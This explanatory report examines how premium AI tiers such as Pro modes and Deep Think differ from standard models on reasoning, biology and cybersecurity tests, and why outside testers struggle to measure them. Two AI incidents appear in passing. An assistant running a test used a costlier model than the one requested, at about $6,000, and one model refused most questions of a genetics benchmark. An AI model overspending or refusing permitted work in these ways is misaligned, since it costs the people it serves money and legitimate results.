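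Both o1-pro and o3-pro also work only through OpenAI's newer Responses API, so testers would have had to change any script written for its predecessor, Chat Completions, before using it with these models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra accepts requests through Chat Completions but cannot call the customer's tools there. An agent test that still uses Chat Completions will therefore fail or measure the model without tools.

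An experienced team can fix these engineering problems in hours or days. They mostly affect small groups with old scripts and large public leaderboards that run every model the same way. A timeout can still distort a score if the script counts a missing answer as wrong, because the hardest questions take longest.

### Hidden settings and missing records

App users often can't tell exactly which configuration they used. In September 2025 OpenAI gave Pro subscribers a "Heavy" thinking setting for GPT-5, which made the model reason longer. OpenAI did not give an equivalent API effort level in its notice, so outsiders could not be sure which API test, if any, matched the setting.

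An app can also change while keeping the same name. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro in the chat window to use plugins and tools better and to let several agents work on parts of a task in parallel. A September score for "GPT-6 Pro" may therefore come from a different configuration than the one subscribers had in November. In the later version, users can open a finished task and see what each agent did.

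Testers get better but still incomplete records through the API. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens the model used and charges for them, but it does not return the reasoning itself, so a tester who sees that a model thought for longer cannot read its full working to find where it went wrong.

The company that hosts a model can also cause testers to run the wrong mode without knowing it. OpenAI sells some models through other companies' cloud services, and OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many model providers, found that Amazon's service accepts the pro setting but silently ignores it. A tester who used Amazon directly could turn on pro mode, get no error and publish the standard mode's score as a pro score. Comparing token counts with and without the setting would probably reveal the mistake.

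### Contracts and applications

OpenAI bans automated data extraction even on its most expensive subscriptions, and it can restrict the accounts of users who break this rule. The ban mostly deters organisations with a reputation or a contract to protect. Someone planning a crime is unlikely to care, so the ban may hinder careful testers more than the people whose misuse they worry about.

Testers must apply for access to some configurations and wait for a decision. In February 2026 Google began taking applications from researchers, engineers and companies for API access to Deep Think. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets people and organisations that apply and pass its checks use more of a model's abilities for defensive security work, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Established institutes are better placed to pass such checks than students or independent researchers.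 Selecting testers also makes results harder to reproduce, because readers who doubt them may not get the same access.

Safeguards can also limit outside testing of a model that anyone can access. When OpenAI ran GeneBench Pro, a test of long genetics and biology analyses, it left out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the model refused most of the questions. Outside testers can then measure only what the safeguards let through, and they learn little about the model's underlying ability.

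Access also depended on location. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computer, even between conversations. Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area could not use them at launch, so a tester there could not have gained access by buying an ordinary subscription.

### How many people had the stronger version

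There are usage figures for ChatGPT and Codex, but far fewer for the premium tiers. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, more than 50 million paying consumer subscribers and 1.6 million weekly Codex users. It reported the Codex figure days after GPT-5.3-Codex reached the API. Not every Codex user had chosen that model, but outside testers' lack of access to it before then plausibly affected roughly a million people.

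Codex has since become easier to get. From July 2026, OpenAI let people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan use Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model, while subscribers to Plus and more expensive plans could also choose the stronger Sol. Any ChatGPT user can now try Codex, but tests that exclude agent products don't cover it.

At first, only people on OpenAI's $200 plan could use Deep Research. OpenAI extended it to the $20 Plus plan on 25 February 2025, with ten queries a month, and gave free users a lighter version that April. It added API access two months later. By then, the product was open to several hundred million people, but outside tests of standard models did not include it. OpenAI has given no reliable count of how many people used it.

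The premium reasoning tiers reach far fewer people. San Diego State University's *Comparison of ChatGPT Plans* lists o1 pro mode as exclusive to the $200 plan, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still listed GPT-5.5 Pro only for the Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI has not broken down its 50 million consumer subscribers by plan. If 1% paid for Pro, half a million people would have it, but the real share could easily be several times larger or smaller. Google and xAI have given no comparable figures for the plans that include Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy.

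Leaving out a tier with a few hundred thousand users changes little when the question is about ordinary use of AI, such as how well it helps people write software. But the number of users is a poor guide to the risk of severe misuse, since one capable attacker may be enough and $200 or $300 a month is a small expense for a serious criminal.

### The position in December 2026

OpenAI has mostly stopped selling its premium tier as a separate model. As late as June 2026, its *Reasoning models* guide directed developers with especially hard problems to gpt-5.5-pro, but its *GPT-5.6* guide tells them to switch on pro mode instead. OpenRouter describes "GPT-6 Astra Pro" as the same model with pro mode on. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenRouter lists a Pro variant of GPT-6.2 Astra at the standard price per token. GPT-5.2 Pro cost twelve times as much per token as GPT-5.2.

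OpenAI still offers pro mode as a separate setting from "max" effort. A tester who chooses max effort but leaves the mode on standard has not tested the premium tier. GPT-5.6 defaults to medium effort even in pro mode, so a tester has to select both pro mode and max effort to test the strongest single-model setting.

OpenAI's "ultra" setting is still available only in the company's own products. It coordinates several agents, four by default when OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5.6. Willison used it with both GPT-6.2 models in the command-line version of Codex. In the API, the highest effort level for GPT-6 Astra is max. Developers can build what OpenAI calls "ultra-like" systems with a multi-agent feature that the company is still testing, but these systems may not divide up the work the way ultra does.

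The same is largely true of OpenAI's other agent products. The menu of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* documentation lists an Agents API with web search, computer use, scheduled jobs and isolated computers hosted by OpenAI. Testers can use these parts to build an agent that resembles a dot or a Codex cloud task, but they lack the product's exact instructions and memory, so they can test only a similar system.

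Anthropic's arrangement is simpler for testers because the top effort setting on Claude Fable 5.2 covers what OpenAI divides between effort and pro mode. The independent tester Artificial Analysis has run the model at this setting, called max. According to Willison, Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same on the API as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google opened the standard Gemini 4 Carbon model to developers and consumers on the same day, 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). It is unclear whether Google has extended API access to Deep Think beyond approved applicants.

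xAI has moved part of the way. During 2026 it offered developers a multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, a successor to Grok 4, in which several agents work on one request. This resembles Grok 4 Heavy but does not make the 2025 product available for testing. Whether xAI's current top subscription includes anything stronger than its API is also unclear.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the new models for ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. In early December, the premium option in the ordinary chat window still seemed to be GPT-6 Pro, which runs on the older GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*. An API tester who turns on pro mode for GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore be using a newer model than a subscriber who selects Pro in the chat window, though without the parallel agents that OpenAI has built into the app.

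## How much do premium tiers add on mathematics and reasoning tests?

On the hardest FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's Pro settings have solved two to six more out of 48 than standard models of the same generation. On other mathematics and reasoning tests, they have usually scored less than five percentage points higher. Some published results show much larger gaps, but most of these compare a premium tier with a standard model that has older weights or fewer tools.

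### FrontierMath in 2025

In Epoch AI's test, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 29% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 10% on Tier 4, the hardest. Both were records at the time. A June 2025 preview of the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 10% on the easier tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Deep Think scored nearly three times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides extra computation, it had web search, which Epoch's harness did not give Gemini 2.5 Pro, and possibly extra training. API errors also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, because Epoch counted 21 of the 290 problems as wrong after the API repeatedly failed to return an answer. Even if the model had solved all 21, it would have scored only about 17%, so the errors explain less than half of the gap.

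Deep Think scored only slightly higher than OpenAI's standard model, GPT-5, which had scored 27% on the same tiers at high effort and averaged 29% in Epoch's later 32-run experiment. A tester who knew only the standard API models would have badly underestimated what Gemini subscribers had, but would have had a fairly accurate idea of the best score any AI system had reached on these tiers.

Epoch AI tested three premium tiers on Tier 4 by entering the 48 private problems into their apps. GPT-5 Pro solved six, Deep Think solved five, and Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer than either. GPT-5 Pro also solved six in a later API run, for a total of eight different problems across the two runs. The standard Grok 4 had solved one problem in July, but timeouts and network errors affected eight of its 48 attempts, so that result is a poor baseline for Grok 4 Heavy.

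Together, the premium tiers solved nine problems, eight of which earlier runs had already solved at least once. The extra computation mostly let one product solve, in one or two attempts, problems that AI models had occasionally solved before.

FrontierMath grades only the final answer, which can hide bad reasoning. Epoch also gave Deep Think two problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, ten times each, and judged the proofs. Deep Think never solved either problem, though on one it reached the right number four times, each time with a completely wrong argument. Two professional mathematicians who tried Deep Think on their own research found it helpful and about as good as other leading models. One found that in six of eight cases it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result, and that GPT-5 Pro's citations were substantially better.

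### What 48 problems can establish

GPT-5 Pro's lead of one problem over Deep Think says almost nothing about which was better. If the 48 problems are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a score of p = 6/48, or 12.5%, has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.125 × 0.875 / 48) = 4.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, which gives a range of 3% to 22%. This formula is unreliable when a model solves only a few problems, and Wilson's method is a common alternative for such cases. It gives 6% to 25% for GPT-5 Pro and 5% to 22% for Deep Think. For the standard Grok 4, which solved one problem, it gives 0.4% to 11%, which overlaps with both.

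Grading errors can be as large as the differences between models. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had rejected correct answers to a Tier 4 problem, including one from GPT-5 Pro.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 40%, a tester would need about 350 problems for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same ones. Tier 4 has far fewer than 350 problems, so a tester using it can detect a very large gain from a premium tier but will usually miss a moderate one.

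### The same model with and without Pro

The best comparisons come from two 2026 OpenAI announcements, *Introducing GPT-5.4* and *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which give scores for standard models and their Pro versions side by side. The table combines figures from both. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, are sets of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

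| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 40.7% | – | 47.6% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 18.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% | 35.4% | 39.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 86.2% | 90.5% | 93.7% | 94.5% | 95.0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 93.6% | – |
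| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 34.5% | 36.6% | 39.8% | 42.7% | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 45.5% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 58.7% | 52.2% | 57.2% |

OpenAI ran the models at "xhigh", their top effort level at the time, but GPT-5.2 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score comes from the lower "high" setting. That may be one reason Pro added only 1.3 points on that test with GPT-5.2 but 10 points with GPT-5.4.

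The Pro version scored higher in every pair in the table. But when OpenAI measured performance on GDPval, which tests professional work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations, GPT-5.4 Pro scored one point below GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.6 points below GPT-5.5.

Gains were small on GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1, where the standard models already answered most questions correctly. But on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, where scores had plenty of room to rise, Pro added only 2.4 points with GPT-5.4 and 0.7 with GPT-5.5. Perhaps most of the remaining problems were too hard for the model, as in Epoch's 32-run experiment with GPT-5. Epoch also later found that some of the problems were faulty.

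On Tier 4, Pro solved six more problems with GPT-5.2, five more with GPT-5.4 and two more with GPT-5.5. Since both versions attempted the same problems, a paired test can check whether such a difference is likely to be luck. The test counts only the problems that one version solved and the other missed, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would.

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved nine. If Pro solved the same nine plus six others, the split is six to nothing, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6). If the standard model solved one problem that Pro missed, the split becomes seven to one, and the probability of a split at least that uneven rises to 7%. Pro quite likely did miss such a problem, since two runs of GPT-5 Pro each missed two problems that the other solved. For GPT-5.4, even the split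 most favourable to Pro, five to nothing, has a 6% probability. No single pair is therefore strong evidence, but Pro scored higher in all three generations, so it probably does help on Tier 4.

Different tools may have contributed to GPT-5.2 Pro's lead. Epoch AI tested the model by hand on the ChatGPT website because API requests kept timing out, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, the same result as in OpenAI's table. ChatGPT had given GPT-5 Pro web search in the 2025 tests and probably gave it to GPT-5.2 Pro too, while Epoch's usual harness offers only Python. In The Decoder's report of the same tests, GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort scored 17%, or eight problems. OpenAI's table lists nine, and the extra problem may be the one that Epoch's grader had wrongly rejected, since GPT-5.2 was among the models affected by that error.

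OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, but the results do not suggest that this gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 problems and 50% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively.

### What ten standard runs could predict

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports ten more runs of the standard GPT-5.4 on Tier 4, which show how much a tester could have learned without access to Pro. At least one of the ten runs solved 38% of the problems, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in its single run.

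A tester who counted every problem solved in any of the ten standard runs would therefore have predicted Pro's score almost exactly. The close match may be luck, since five or twenty runs could have given a different figure. The two sets of solved problems also differed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. One of the standard runs solved another problem that no model had solved before.

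Pro had to return a single answer, while the ten standard runs could return several. Pro cost 12 times as much per token as the standard model, so one Pro run may have cost about as much as ten standard runs, depending on how many tokens each used.

GPT-5.5, OpenAI's next standard model, came out about seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro and cost a sixth as much per token. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 Pro on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (51.7% against 50.0%) and ARC-AGI-2 (85.0% against 83.3%), and solved one problem fewer on FrontierMath Tier 4. On these tests, a tester who could run only standard models would therefore have seen roughly the ability of GPT-5.4 Pro within two months. GPT-5.4 Pro still scored clearly higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (58.7% against 52.2%).

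### Newer weights and extra computation

Google's February 2026 upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, 7.5 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard model Google released a week later. The gain from extra computation had seemed much larger at launch, when The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* listed the upgrade next to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 31.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%.

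The upgraded Deep Think ran on the newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is therefore the right baseline for measuring what the mode added. Google DeepMind says the mode builds on that model, and the blogger thezvi calls it a "runtime configuration" of Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The next table adds Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). MMMU-Pro tests understanding of images such as diagrams and charts.

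| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 80.5% | 81.5% |

Deep Think scores 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. The newer standard model accounts for 46 of those points (86%), and Deep Think mode adds the other 7.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap is 10.9 points, and the newer model accounts for 6.9 of them (63%). On MMMU-Pro, all three scores are within a point of each other.

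The 7.5-point gain on ARC-AGI-2 is still useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 22.9% of the test and Deep Think failed 15.4%, so the mode cut failures by about a third.

The two differences between ARC-AGI-2 scores are fairly trustworthy because ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified all three scores. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam are less comparable. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), Google measured Deep Think's score itself but took Gemini 3 Pro's from an outside leaderboard. It is unclear how much the newer weights contributed to Deep Think's gain in competitive programming. Deep Think had a Codeforces rating of 3,455, against 2,512 for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google reported Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on a different programming test.

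Until Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, outside testers who relied on Google's standard API models had a model that scored 31.1%, while AI Ultra subscribers had a system that scored 84.6%. Within days, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announced the new model for developers and consumers at the same time, and the gap fell to 7.5 points. Most of the original gap had come from Google releasing new weights to premium subscribers first.

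### Scores for systems that subscribers never got

The error was in the opposite direction for o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported results for a preview of the model on ARC-AGI-1. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested it with six attempts per puzzle and with 1,024 attempts. The larger number took about 172 times as much computation.

| Puzzles | Score with 6 attempts | Score with 1,024 attempts |
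|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 82.8% | 91.5% |

A 172-fold increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added 1.6 points on average on the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize later used o3-pro's token price to estimate the cost per puzzle at $26 for the cheaper setting and $4,560 for the expensive one. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5.

Customers never got the o3 preview that ARC Prize tested. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was a different version. The preview had also trained on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The 87.5% score belongs to the preview rather than the o3 on sale, and the test was run at a cost that few customers would pay.

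ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. By comparison, the expensive o3 run on the semi-private puzzles cost an estimated $456,000. A spending limit keeps published scores closer to what ordinary customers might get, but it leaves out what a company or government with a large budget could do.

Google's Olympiad gold in July 2025 is a milder case. The gold-medal system scored 83% and the Deep Think that Google sold to subscribers scored 61%, a difference of a little more than one full problem. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% in a test by MathArena, which runs models on recent mathematics contests.

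That 32% already reflects a lot of extra computation. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the model wrote 32 attempts for each solution it submitted and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. An ordinary API request would probably have done worse. But a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles reported gold-medal performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a custom harness and no further training. A skilled API customer may therefore have been able to get better results from the standard model than a subscriber got from Deep Think.

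The contest also did little to distinguish these systems, because the gold-medal systems solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. Those five were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, and the sixth was exceptionally hard. Epoch saw the result mainly as an improvement in reliability, because earlier models could already solve problems of similar difficulty some of the time.

### Scores near the ceiling

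The 2025 and early 2026 FrontierMath scores are now mostly of historical interest, partly because the test had many errors. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of its 350 problems and removed another 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The changes affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. A premium tier gets no credit for correctly solving a problem whose answer key is wrong, so the errors probably hid some of the gains over standard models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all scores rose after the corrections, while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

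Standard models have since come close to the maximum score on the corrected test. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems, so a premium version could solve at most one more. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 87.8%. GPT-6 Astra also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which leaves little room for extra computation to improve those results.

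Effort settings now matter at least as much as the premium label. During the dispute over Deep Think in February 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed to a "massive difference" between GPT-5.2's low and extra-high effort settings on the hardest tests. A tester who chooses a low setting can therefore considerably understate a standard model's ability. Brown proposed that testers account for what they spend on computation, for example by estimating the score a model would achieve with $1,000 and a good harness.

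More effort does not guarantee a better answer to a given question. When Epoch corrected the wording of a faulty Tier 4 problem in January 2026 and reran the strongest models on it, GPT-5.2 solved it at high effort but not at xhigh.

OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra give only the best score at any effort level, so they do not show how much the effort level affects scores. Choosing the best of several results also raises a score slightly through luck. The tables have no separate figures for GPT-6 Astra Pro, although OpenAI announced it for subscribers at the same time.

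Humanity's Last Exam is one test where a premium tier could still show a clear gain. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, the same as GPT-5.5 Pro and slightly below GPT-5.4 Pro's 58.7%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Differences in search tools and blocked websites may partly explain these scores, so the older Pro models were not necessarily as strong as GPT-6 Astra on these questions.

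## Do premium tiers score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities?

Developers have published few side-by-side results on dangerous capabilities for a premium tier and its standard model. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 are the most complete, and they show modest gains from Pro on three biology tests and none on a fourth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning threshold for weapons-related knowledge, the clearest case of a premium tier changing a developer's risk assessment. In cybersecurity tests, the number of tokens a tester allows has made a more visible difference to scores than any premium tier.

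### GPT-5.5 with and without Pro

OpenAI published the following biology results in April 2026. The thresholds are the scores at which OpenAI would start to worry or investigate, except in the last row, where 80% is an expert panel's score.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry knowledge | 30 points above GPT-5.4 | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| DNA design | 80% | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% |
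| Protein binding | 50% | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% |

The biochemistry test covers general skills, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, that correlate with biological risk but don't directly create it. Pro scored 6.9 points above GPT-5.5 and 8.3 above GPT-5.4. OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30%, which it measures in percentage points, would call for a closer look, so Pro was far below the threshold. Pro's improvement as a percentage of GPT-5.4's score was 27%, which is much closer to 30%.

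In the DNA test, a model designs sequences that should bind strongly to one of 11 known proteins, with 50 prompts for each protein. The score is the share of designs that beat those of a simple, freely available program. If OpenAI ran each of the 550 prompts once, GPT-5.5 beat the program on 76 and Pro on 91. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five if the two settings were equally good. Both scores are far below the threshold.

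In the protein test, the model must identify which of five similar candidates binds to a target. Exactly one does, but OpenAI does not tell the model that. The model gets four attempts and needs only one success. Picking one candidate at random would succeed one time in five on each attempt, so scores near zero are odd. The models may have named several candidates, or none, in which case the test measured their guesses about the number of binders as much as their knowledge of proteins. Whatever the reason, the models showed almost no ability on this test for Pro's extra computation to improve.

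The last test is the only one in which Pro crossed a threshold that the standard model did not. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that people normally gain by working in a laboratory or by asking those who do. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, and has never published them, so models cannot have memorised the answers.

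OpenAI does not state how many questions the test has. If Pro answered each question once, the shortest test that could produce its score of 81.67% has 60 questions, 49 of them answered correctly. On a 60-question test, the experts' 80% is 48 correct answers, so Pro would have beaten them by one question, and the 95% confidence interval around its score would run from 70% to 89%. Some models refuse some of these questions, and with a one-question margin, the way OpenAI counted a single refusal could have determined whether Pro outscored the experts.

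The crossing had no practical consequence because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry and had applied the safeguards for that rating. A gain of a few points would matter more for a model just below the threshold for a rating.

### GPT-5 Pro on five biology tests

OpenAI gives its "High" rating to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2025, it judged that gpt-5-thinking, the standard version of GPT-5, was close to that threshold. OpenAI also ran its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro, because the parallel computation Pro uses can raise some scores, and decided to treat both as High.

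One of the five tests consists of long written questions about the stages of a biological attack, and another model grades the answers against expert rubrics. The other four have human scores for comparison.

| Test | Task | Questions | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Work out what went wrong in an experiment, using text and images | 350 | 22.1% (median) |
| ProtocolQA | Fix a serious error in a published protocol | 108 | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) |
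| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Answer questions that normally require hands-on experience | Not stated | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix an error in an unpublished protocol | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

Every model beat the median expert in virology. None reached either expert score on ProtocolQA, where ChatGPT Agent with web browsing did best. On tacit knowledge, every model scored above 63% and none scored above 80%, and the older o3 scored highest. The standard gpt-5-thinking scored highest on TroubleshootingBench, one point ahead of o3.

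GPT-5 Pro led on none of the last three tests, and on TroubleshootingBench it did no better than the same model without the extra computation. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, so its scores have a standard error of about four points. Pro could have had a small advantage that didn't show up in the scores, but a large one is unlikely.

### The early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The company also sets an alert threshold below each level to flag when a model is getting close. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties.

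The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached this level, though its accurate and detailed answers might lower some barriers. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and left open whether it had reached the critical level. Google released the model with additional safeguards as a precaution.

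Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google reported. Google averaged these scores over 100 runs with the answer options in a different order each time, so the higher scores are unlikely to be luck. Deep Think also answered the same open-ended questions as earlier models. Its answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but it did not consistently get through all the difficult steps.

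Google also asked 8 internal and 7 external experts to work through specific attack scenarios with the model. The experts estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that it gave substantial help with some parts of an attack compared with searching the web. Google DeepMind says this exercise and the model's general abilities were the main reasons for the alert.

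Deep Think had its own extra training, so it is hard to tell how much of its difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro came from parallel thinking. Google also ran the expert exercise on top of its usual tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro might have looked more worrying if 15 experts had examined it in the same way. The outside groups that tested Deep Think reported a milder result, with some increase in ability but also inconsistencies and errors that only an expert would notice.

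Deep Think stood out less in AI research. On five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that each take a human engineer several hours, it performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, better on some tasks and worse on others.

### An accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro

Outside testers have produced at least one relevant result by mistake. In early 2026, Parv Mahajan and a colleague were preparing a safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and wanted scores for the standard GPT-5.2 on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which was helping them run the tests, called GPT-5.2 Pro instead, which cost about $6,000.

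The scores were noticeably higher than Mahajan and his colleague had expected. On FigQA, the part of LAB-Bench that asks about figures in scientific papers, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools scored around 78%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They looked for a published safety result to check this against and found none for GPT-5.2 Pro.

The result suggests that Pro may be considerably better at reading scientific figures, but it doesn't show how much Pro added. Measuring that would require running the standard GPT-5.2 on the same questions with the same harness and prompts. That run would have cost about $500 for the same number of tokens, because the standard model cost a twelfth as much per token. The comparison with Claude doesn't isolate Pro's effect, because it involves another company's model and different tools. A single run also doesn't measure the variation between runs, and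 people are more likely to report an accidental run when its score is surprising.

FigQA is also only loosely related to dangerous capabilities. Reading charts is useful in almost any laboratory, and a model that does it well may still be unable to help someone through the hard parts of making a weapon.

### Cybersecurity tests that leave no room for a difference

OpenAI did not run its capture-the-flag test on GPT-5.5 Pro because the standard GPT-5.5 already solved nearly all of it, leaving Pro almost no room to score higher. Skipping the test saved money and lost little information, but only a harder test could show whether Pro was better at hacking.

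Scoring can also hide a difference between tiers. OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each challenge and reports pass@12, the estimated chance that a model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. Suppose the standard model solves a certain kind of challenge 30% of the time and the premium tier solves it 50% of the time. That 20-point gap on a single attempt nearly disappears over 12 attempts, where the rates are 98.6% and almost 100%. The hidden string in a capture-the-flag challenge also confirms which attempt succeeded, so the test gives the standard model much of what a premium tier provides, namely repeated attempts and a way to pick the right one.

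Google's tests of Deep Think also counted a cybersecurity challenge as solved if one of 10 or 20 attempts succeeded. Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. Google DeepMind called this an improvement on earlier models, but not a substantial one, and outside testers found Deep Think's abilities similar to those of earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, so the premium tier did not change Google's assessment in this area.

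OpenAI's CVE-Bench test is better suited to the comparison because it measures consistency, averaging the results of single attempts instead of counting the best of many. OpenAI ran both versions of GPT-5.5 on 34 challenges in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. Both versions scored slightly higher than previous models, and OpenAI did not report a notable gap between them.

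OpenAI's harder tests also left little room to score above GPT-5.5. In one, a model has to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, and GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 14 of 15 scenarios. In the most demanding test, a model works for days on widely used, well-defended software, pursuing many lines of investigation in parallel. GPT-5.5 found promising flaws but could not turn them into a complete working attack. That setup probably used far more computation than a Pro subscriber's request, so the result is somewhat reassuring about Pro too, although the test did not include Pro itself.

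### What a larger token budget does

A tester who cannot use a premium tier can still let a standard model work for longer, which has turned out to matter a great deal in cybersecurity. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests with the security company Irregular in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Until recently, such budgets had seemed wasteful because models lost track of the task and stopped making progress. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

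Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of roughly 5 points for each of about 4.6 doublings in the budget.

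At the 50-million-token limit, these runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A whole evaluation can still be expensive because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

UK AISI also measures the effect in human working time. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts this length at about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Raising the budget 20-fold therefore raised the length about sevenfold. No biology result for premium tiers shows a change close to that size.

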